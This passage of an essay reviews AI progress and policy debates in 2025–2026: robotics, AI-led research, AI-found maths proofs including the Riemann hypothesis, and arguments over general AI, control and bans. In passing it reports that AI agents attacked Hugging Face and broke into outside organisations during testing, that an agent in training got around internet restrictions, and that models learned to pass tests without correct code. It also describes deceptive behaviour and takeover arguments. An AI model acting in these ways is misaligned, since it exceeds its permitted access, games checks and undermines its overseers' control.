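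Machines are further behind at physical work. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, research teams programmed simulated robots to do 50 household chores, and the winning entry scored about 26%, including partial credit for unfinished chores. Driverless cars show that a machine can do a physical job well, but only after many years of work on that one job.

Difficulty learning on the job may be the most important limit on AI systems in office work. In 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared the problem to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and giving written instructions to the next beginner. However good the instructions became, no pupil would play well. Companies do something similar when they have an agent keep notes and read them before its next task. Notes work for facts, such as which supplier is unreliable, but less well for skills that people learn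 through practice.

### How much AI research AI does

AI research is the work that matters most for the speed of AI progress. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate. Even if the work that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as fast.

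Anthropic also says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems in May. That is a weak measure of progress, since a model may use more lines than a person would for the same job, and people choose what to build.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed a person to intervene, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

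Outside researchers have found a similar division of labour. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result. Two cases are a very small sample, and people may judge a rival version of their own paper harshly. Still, the agents could run experiments but could not turn them into findings that experts accepted.

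I. J. Good's intelligence explosion requires more than AI that helps with research, because the process fades out if each improvement leads to a smaller one. Naam argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) that the evidence showed no such explosion, and he read OpenAI's results on its own research tasks as flat. Epoch's combined index of AI ability had also risen steadily, by about 14 points a year, since September 2024.

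METR's November estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before complicates this picture. But even a real doubling wouldn't show that the process can sustain itself, because ever-smaller improvements can add up to a doubling before they stop.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

AI has made its most surprising advances in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the average result took the equivalent of three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, and the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems. That is about one family for every 11 problems, though OpenAI published only the results it considered significant.

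The AI-written math papers OpenAI released include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of what computers can solve efficiently. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that OpenAI didn't publish its prompts and that the panel of mathematicians it consulted has not endorsed the findings.

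Two days after the release, Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) put the number of manuscripts verified in Lean at 162, or 22%. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI can write proofs that a computer can check step by step. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI had already withdrawn three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error, and that it revised 14 others. Those 17 are only about 2% of the total, but mathematicians need far longer than a few days to read 722 papers, so more errors are likely to emerge.

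Even a proof that passes Lean can leave doubts about the paper that comes with it. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow and carries a $1 million prize. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the written proof, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, so the result is probably right, but mathematicians who read the paper may be studying a different proof that no computer has checked.

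In late October OpenAI claimed a result on another of the prize problems, in the mathematics behind particle physics. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The claim deserves little weight until others can examine the proof.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how evenly prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a formula from the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss gives about 78,627, an error of 129. If the hypothesis is true, the error for primes up to x is less than √x × ln(x)/(8π) for every x above 2,657. For a million, that limit is about 550. A computer can easily check the limit for a million, but showing that it holds for every x above 2,657 requires a proof.

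On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an unreleased version of Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean code, without a conventional written proof. Three months earlier, Anthropic had said it didn't expect the methods Claude was using on the problem to lead to a proof, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

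The next day, both the organisation that develops Lean and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main mathematics library, certified the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they ran it through several independent checking programs, so that a bug in one would be unlikely to let an error through. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Eisenstadt and Metz, for *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, that he had also checked it on his own computer and knew of at least three other successful checks.

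These programs can confirm only that the code proves the statement written in it. Someone still has to check that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Two further tools did this by comparing it with the version in Lean's library, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The certificate covers the original hypothesis, not the more general one that Alpöge says he has also proved. A team has since cut the code to about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of its original length.

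By early December, the proof had been checked about as thoroughly as a proof that nobody fully understands can be. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reported that the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize. The institute's rules require publication and at least two years of scrutiny before any award.

Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that Claude then supplied key steps in areas where he was not an expert, and that he admitted in a footnote that his own summary of them "might make zero sense". Alpöge could not have supplied those steps himself, but an amateur with the same model might have made no progress.

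Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to see the proof as the moment when AI overtook humans in arguably the hardest kind of thinking. That may be true of finding proofs, but mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking and explain why the answers are true. They are still trying to work out from this proof why the hypothesis is true.

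### Can language models lead to superintelligence?

Ten weeks before the announcement, Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) that nobody knows how to build superintelligent AI. He argues that building it would take many major technical innovations, if it is possible at all, and that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. He dismisses the idea that models will design their own successors as a Silicon Valley trope from the 1960s that companies use to avoid discussing technical details.

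The proof makes it harder to share Newport's confidence that superintelligence is far off, though it doesn't refute him, because superintelligence means far exceeding people in nearly every field and this is one field. He may also be right that making models bigger won't be enough, but wrong to conclude that superintelligence is therefore distant. Besides making models bigger, companies have improved them through practice with automatic scoring and given them tools and better ways to manage their context. If such additions keep working, the innovations he thinks are missing may be fairly ordinary engineering.

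Newport is right that the idea of self-improving AI is old, but that isn't evidence against it. The figures on AI research are more useful, and so far they support a middle position, in which AI does a growing share of the work and people still provide much of the judgment.

LeCun calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (Alliancy, September 2026, *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*). One of his older arguments is that errors accumulate. If a model has a fixed chance e of making an error at each step and can't recover, the chance that n steps are all correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. By this formula, a model that makes one error per million lines would have about one chance in 24 million of writing a correct proof of 17 million lines.

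Claude and Alpöge avoided this problem because Lean rejects faulty steps and the model can then try again. LeCun's formula therefore still applies when nothing catches the errors, but not when a language model works with a reliable checker. In programming, tests are a partial checker, though models have learned to pass them without writing correct code. There may be no way to check a business strategy or a diagnosis until it is too late to correct a mistake.

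His other main argument is that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. He calculates that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as there is in a large language model's training text. The amount of data isn't a good measure of its value, since much of what a child sees is the same few rooms. But the robots' poor results with housework fit his view, and a proof about prime numbers doesn't count against it. Language models would challenge LeCun's view more directly if they learned to run a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen, or got better at an ordinary job by doing it, without the new kind of system he thinks they need.

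## 2025 and 2026: the dispute over what to build first

Many AI researchers shared LeCun's doubts in early 2025. The AAAI, the scientific society whose fellows Etzioni had polled nine years earlier, surveyed 475 people for a report by 24 experienced researchers, including Etzioni and Russell (AAAI, 2025). Of those who answered, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI. When asked about priorities, 77% preferred designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23% preferred pursuing general AI directly.

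About two-thirds of the respondents worked mainly in universities, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered those on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a body. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* gives the 76% as a share of all 475 respondents, but fewer people probably answered that question.

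The 76% isn't a forecast of when general AI will arrive, because a respondent could doubt that scaling would work and still expect a new method to produce it within a few years. Among those who answered the reasoning questions, 62% thought that human-level reasoning would need at least half of its techniques to be symbolic, or based on explicit rules and logic. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis partly fits that view, since Claude worked with Lean, a symbolic system. But Anthropic produced the proof by giving a language model a proof checker, which is a smaller change in method than many of the sceptics seem to have expected.

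The 77% is weaker evidence than it looks, because few people would choose an unacceptable balance of risk and benefit. It also doesn't show support for task-specific AI, since a general system could have an acceptable balance too. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that most respondents didn't support halting research on general AI until researchers know how to control it.

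### Is general AI a good goal?

Barfield (2025) reported in *Startups and academics clash* that the heads of AI companies were announcing that general AI was close, and that many researchers dismissed this as marketing. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argued in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the goal of general AI makes researchers worse at choosing what to work on, whether or not anyone can reach it.

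People who share the goal of building general AI may not agree on what it is. OpenAI's charter defines it by the work it can do. But according to press reports from December 2024, OpenAI had agreed with Microsoft that it would have achieved general AI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. These definitions can give different results, since a company could make that much from a popular chatbot and a lot of advertising, or build a system that matched people at everything and give it away.

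A vague goal also makes claims hard to refute. A hospital can check a company's claim that its model detects sepsis four hours earlier than doctors do, but no result from the hospital would count against a claim that the model is a step towards general AI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubted that benchmarks solve this, because a benchmark soon becomes a target. They were sceptical even of Chollet's tests, which he designed partly to encourage researchers to try new approaches.

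They use the term "generality debt" for relying on a flexible system to put off decisions that somebody will have to make later, with more effort. A hospital that buys an assistant for "anything the staff need" has put off deciding what the assistant is for, and nobody can write a proper test until it decides. By contrast, Wong and colleagues could find the faults in the Epic sepsis model because its purpose was clear.

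Incentives and luck can also lock in a field's goals for a long time. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that researchers neglected neural networks for decades while the AI industry concentrated on expert systems. This is a good argument for trying several approaches but a poor one for task-specific AI, because expert systems were the task-specific option and neural networks later produced both AlphaFold and the generalist models.

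They recommend pursuing many specific goals, spreading computing power more evenly among them, and giving a say to the people affected and to experts in other fields. They admit that defining general AI better, for example in levels like those for driverless cars, might avoid some of the problems. But they think people value general AI as a goal mostly because it unites the field behind one vision, which conflicts with having many goals. They also think the words "intelligence" and "general" now carry so much hope and fear that careful definitions won't help. If the field must have a single goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings.

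That goal is at least as vague as general AI, and everyone in this dispute would claim to share it. The rest of their advice is more useful. Someone who follows it would start with a problem, such as late diagnosis of sepsis, and then look for the system that solves it best. Sometimes that would be a generalist model, so choosing the task first is different from choosing task-specific AI.

### AI as normal technology

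In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason for concentrating on applications. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do so. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Better models speed up only the first step. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic program still has to retrain its staff, change its procedures and settle who is liable for mistakes.

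They agree with the argument from misspecified goals that a machine which took every instruction literally would be dangerous if it had a lot of power, but they think nobody would give it that power. Suppose someone asks a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as fast as possible, and it runs red lights and steals the paperclips. Its owner would switch it off and its maker would redesign it. Organisations normally try a system on small jobs before trusting it with large ones, so a system without common sense would fail long before anyone let it run a factory.

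A system might deceptively behave well in small jobs, then badly once it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as an engineering problem, which they would handle with better testing and monitoring, access limited to what each system needs, and automatic cut-offs. They think it is a mistake to try to make a model safe in itself. *AI as Normal Technology* (Shin, 2025), a summary written for a reading group in Austin, quotes them comparing this to "trying to make a computer that cannot be used for bad things".

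Later that year, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restated the argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They wrote that benefits and risks appear when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. They also claimed that people can control AI without first giving it the right goals, and that doing so doesn't seem particularly hard.

Gradual trust catches many faults, but only if the early tests measure the right thing. The CoastRunners agent showed its fault in a video game and was never put in charge of a real boat. The program that ranked patients by cost had the wrong objective but passed the usual tests, even though its fault was exactly the kind that Narayanan and Kapoor expect early use to expose.

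The attack on Hugging Face is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor, because it shows that a serious risk can appear before deployment. Most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released, and the harm came while OpenAI was testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a test with a route to the internet is effectively a deployment, and that the attack would have been impossible if OpenAI had limited the agents' access as they recommend. Both points are right, but they only show that organisations should be careful before trusting a system. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that organisations would be careful, and OpenAI, one of the best-funded AI companies in the world, wasn't careful enough even though it had every reason to be.

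Other readers had already questioned how easy control would be. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens calls the claim that control needs no technical breakthroughs "deeply wrong", but thinks some of the policy conclusions may be correct. Members of Shin's reading group worried that people would hand over control in small, reasonable steps. They also noticed that the essay hardly discusses military AI, where secrecy and competition weaken the outside checks that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

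Narayanan and Kapoor point out that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, so a reader can accept one and reject the other. This seems right. The evidence that AlphaFold has so far had little measurable effect on medicine fits their view that benefits spread slowly, but it is irrelevant to whether a company can contain a capable agent.

They also wrote that a new breakthrough should not make anyone doubt their thesis, because the thesis is about how fast AI changes society, not how fast AI improves. They could say this about the Riemann proof, which has so far changed very little outside mathematics. But if breakthroughs don't count as evidence against the thesis, it matters a great deal what evidence would. They hope to turn their agent leaderboard into an early warning of when agents become able to transform a field.

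Their view supports work on applications and industry-specific rules, but it doesn't favour narrow models over general ones. They also oppose trying to stop the spread of advanced AI. They think such restrictions would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, for example by leaving fewer companies in control of it.

### Putting general AI last because it is dangerous

MIRI wants to stop the race to superintelligence for the opposite reason. In *The Problem* (2024), it concludes that human extinction is the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods. It relies on Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments and adds one about speed. In Go, AI went from never beating a professional to never losing to one in about a year, and AlphaGo Zero took three days to go from knowing nothing about the game to playing better than anyone. MIRI expects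 AI to pass human level quickly at other kinds of thinking too, which would leave little time to learn from mistakes.

Go is a favourable example because a program can play millions of games against itself, and the rules determine who won each one. AI has moved almost as fast in mathematics, where Lean can check the answers, but much more slowly in freelance projects and housework. The argument about speed is therefore weaker for work that can't be scored automatically. It would still apply to AI research if most of that research turns out to be work that can be.

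In November 2025 MIRI's governance researchers published a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Aguirre's proposed cap is 1,000 times higher. Training GPT-4 probably took about 20 times the treaty's limit, and training AlphaFold 2 took well under a hundredth of it. The treaty would therefore allow a great deal of task-specific AI and let people keep using many existing generalist models, but companies could not train new generalist models at anything near the current scale.

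The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is much less restrictive. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable. More than 100,000 people signed, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited researchers in AI, and people as different as the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

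The statement opens by praising AI tools for health and prosperity, and its ban would exempt every task-specific system. It would also exempt agents, today's generalist models, and even general AI that matched people without far exceeding them. A company could therefore comply without spending anything on task-specific AI. Developers would also find it hard to know in advance whether a model would be banned, because they often learn what a model can do only after training it. A limit on computing power is a less precise measure of danger, but an inspector can check it before training starts.

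The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 64% of the American adults it polled wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or wanted none ever. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for such restrictions and explained the key terms before polling people, so the exact figures deserve some caution. But even if the 5% figure were 20 points too low, supporters of fast, unregulated development would still be a clear minority.

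### Microsoft's medical superintelligence and China's "AI Plus"

In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed building superintelligence one field at a time. His essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes systems that solve particular problems, work within limits and tend to be specific to one domain. He presented them as an alternative to an unbounded system with a lot of autonomy. Medicine and clean energy were among his first targets.

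Microsoft already had a candidate in medicine. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Harsha Nori and colleagues at the company tested a program called MAI-DxO on difficult published cases. The program could ask questions and order tests before naming the disease. Its best version got 85.5% right, while 21 experienced doctors averaged 20%. The doctors had to work without colleagues, reference books or the internet, so the gap is larger than it would be in a hospital.

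MAI-DxO, however, is a set of instructions rather than a specialised model. It makes a general language model play a panel of doctors who question one another's reasoning. OpenAI's o3 scored 78.6% without the panel, so most of this "medical superintelligence" came from a general model that could also have written malware if someone had asked and its safeguards had failed. Suleyman's limits apply to how Microsoft uses the model, so they don't make it as safe as a narrow system like AlphaGo.

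Microsoft formed its superintelligence team just after renegotiating a contract with OpenAI that had kept it from pursuing general AI by itself. The team may have moved some research towards medicine, but it also added another large company to the race.

China's government has put applications first more consistently. In its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, it told ministries and local governments to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public services and administration. The policy aims for more than 70% of the relevant users to have adopted smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. It sets no date for general AI and doesn't make it the goal.

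China's plan is probably the largest effort anywhere to make AI useful before making it general, and it leads to substantial spending because Chinese officials compete to meet such targets. But the plan explicitly calls for agents, and many of its applications run on generalist models such as DeepSeek's and Alibaba's. Both companies say they are aiming for general AI, and Alibaba's chief executive has talked of superintelligence. Officials who meet the targets also give those companies more customers and more revenue to train their next models.

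### Reasons to build general AI anyway

Supporters of general AI think it would bring far greater benefits than task-specific AI. According to Common Dreams, they expect superintelligent systems to cure diseases, deal with climate change and make discoveries that might otherwise take centuries. Most of medicine lacks the clear question and the archive of answers that AlphaFold had, but a system that could reason about unfamiliar problems might not need them. The Riemann proof supports this somewhat, because no specialised mathematics program had come close.

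Bostrom, of all people, has made the most striking version of the argument. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only the interests of people alive today, who will all die without some great advance in medicine. In its simplest calculation, they have about 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence might give them 1,400. If p is the chance that it kills everyone, building it raises their life expectancy as long as

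(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any p below about 97%. Bostrom doesn't recommend taking a risk like that. The calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it, and he goes on to consider delays. He ends up favouring quick progress towards general AI, with the option of slowing down just before it becomes superintelligent.

The case for delaying superintelligence depends on how much the delay would improve safety. About 0.7% of the world's population dies each year. If superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, a one-year delay would save lives overall only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. A ten-year delay would save lives overall if it cut the risk from 20% to 10%, but not if it cut it only to 18%. This calculation overstates the case for haste because it assumes that cures would arrive at once and leaves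 out people not yet born.

The cures would probably not arrive at once. Suppose a drug takes four years to find and eight to test. An AI that found it instantly would shorten the process from 12 years to eight, and patients would still have to take it for months before anyone knew whether it worked. Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits apply here. The best reply is that a system with a deeper understanding of biology would choose better drugs to test. If three in ten succeeded in trials instead of one in ten, the same number of trials would produce three times as many medicines. Nobody knows whether general AI could do that, or whether specialised models would achieve most of that improvement first.

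A more common argument is that rivals will build general AI whatever anyone else does, and that the United States can't afford to let China get there first. For illustration, suppose that being first is worth 10 to one country and −10 to the other, and that whoever builds superintelligence runs a 20% risk of a disaster worth −100 to both. The values for one country are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
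|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | 0.8 × (−10) − 20 = −28 |
| Build | 0.8 × 10 − 20 = −12 | −20, with an even chance of being first |

Each country does better by holding back if the other holds back, and by building if the other builds, so they need a way to check on each other. But if the risk of disaster is only 2%, building alone is worth 7.8 and holding back together is still worth 0, so each country gains by building no matter what the other does. The argument about rivals therefore can't settle the dispute over danger, because its strength depends on how large the danger is. An American official who thinks the risk is 2% and a Chinese official who thinks it is 20% would also see quite different incentives.

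The argument about China also has a factual weakness, because "AI Plus" shows that beating America to superintelligence is not China's official priority. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety company, told Common Dreams that China is also concerned about extinction and that giving up on international policy so early is "a loser attitude". But the supporters of general AI are right that a company that holds back alone mostly hurts itself. If OpenAI alone had stopped in 2025, its customers could have gone to Anthropic or Google within the week.

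The last argument is that generalist models already do much of the work people once expected of task-specific AI, and often do it better, as in finance and programming contests. A government that paid only for specialised models would get worse results in many fields.

That is a good objection to building a separate model for every job, but it isn't a reason to build anything more general than what exists. A hospital that wants discharge letters can use a generalist model from 2026 for years, and writing them doesn't require a successor that can run a company. The disagreement is about the next model, and the usefulness of the present ones matters mainly because their sales fund it.

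### The pauses of August and September 2026

Two leading companies did slow down in the summer of 2026, though not by choice. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations, stopped external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

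OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. By the end of the month it had paused again because an agent in training had got around its internet restrictions. This time it said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). It also shelved the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

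The September pause applied specifically to tool use, meaning a model's ability to run other software. Without it, OpenAI's most capable systems were for a while closer to Karnofsky's tools than to agents, but they were no narrower, because they could still answer questions on any subject. OpenAI also meant to resume once it trusted its new safeguards, so the pause gave the company time for security work but gave nobody a reason to move to task-specific projects.

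### Amodei's essay and the White House accord

On 12 September, between the two pauses at OpenAI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match the commitment, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

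Embedded evaluators could have changed what happened in June, when OpenAI's staff saw an alert and decided there was no need to stop the test. But evaluators can only report on what a company chooses to build. Amodei wants general AI to arrive more slowly and under better supervision, and none of his three steps would shift research away from it. Of the three, coordinating the pace would require the biggest sacrifice from the companies, but Anthropic and OpenAI made pledges only about evaluators.

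On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The same day, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. Less than a week later he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

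Trump uses "super intelligence" as another name for AI in general, as Common Dreams notes with some irritation. This is a very good example of what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe, a shared term that hides a disagreement. The signers of the October 2025 statement wanted to prohibit superintelligence, but the accord the White House signed under that name a year later prohibits nothing. An audit might make companies somewhat slower and more careful, but it doesn't affect how they divide their money between general and specialised models.

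### Wang's warning and the proposed ban

In late November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, disagreed with his employer's calm tone. Apparently prompted by news of the Riemann proof, he wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that what people did over the next year would have great consequences. He warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself, and said nobody should accept a "handover" of society to it. He thought a good outcome was possible, but probably only if the whole industry left its "default path".

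Wang didn't explain what the other path was. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noticed that Wang had not offered to slow down or stop the superintelligence laboratory he runs at Meta, or asked the government to make him do so. Wang hopes for a technology that gives people more control over their lives. Drexler's services, a collection of task-specific tools and a carefully built superintelligence would all fit that hope equally well, so his warning gives little guidance on where Meta's money should go.

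In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Common Dreams reports that it would prohibit building or deploying superintelligent systems, pause the development of advanced AI until federal safety rules exist, and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology. After Wang's post, Representative Yassamin Ansari argued that Congress couldn't wait until 2027, and Sanders urged the new Democratic majority to act. The president has promised never to stifle AI, so he would presumably veto the bill, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

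Of the 2026 responses, this bill would change incentives the most. A company that could not legally sell a superintelligent system would have less reason to spend billions trying to build one, and some of that money might go to drug design or weather forecasting. But investors might instead take their money out of AI, since many of them invest because they expect AI to become general. The bill would certainly slow general AI, but it might not help task-specific AI. The moratorium on new data centres that Sanders has separately called for would restrict both, because specialised models run on the same chips.

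Some critics think the whole argument about superintelligence is a distraction. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein replied to Wang that there is "no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the danger is the people who control the technology. The first claim is much too confident after the Riemann proof, but governments already use AI for mass surveillance and automated warfare. A program that recognises faces in a crowd is as task-specific as AlphaFold, so a ban on superintelligence would not cover it, and a policy of putting task-specific AI first might fund more programs like it.
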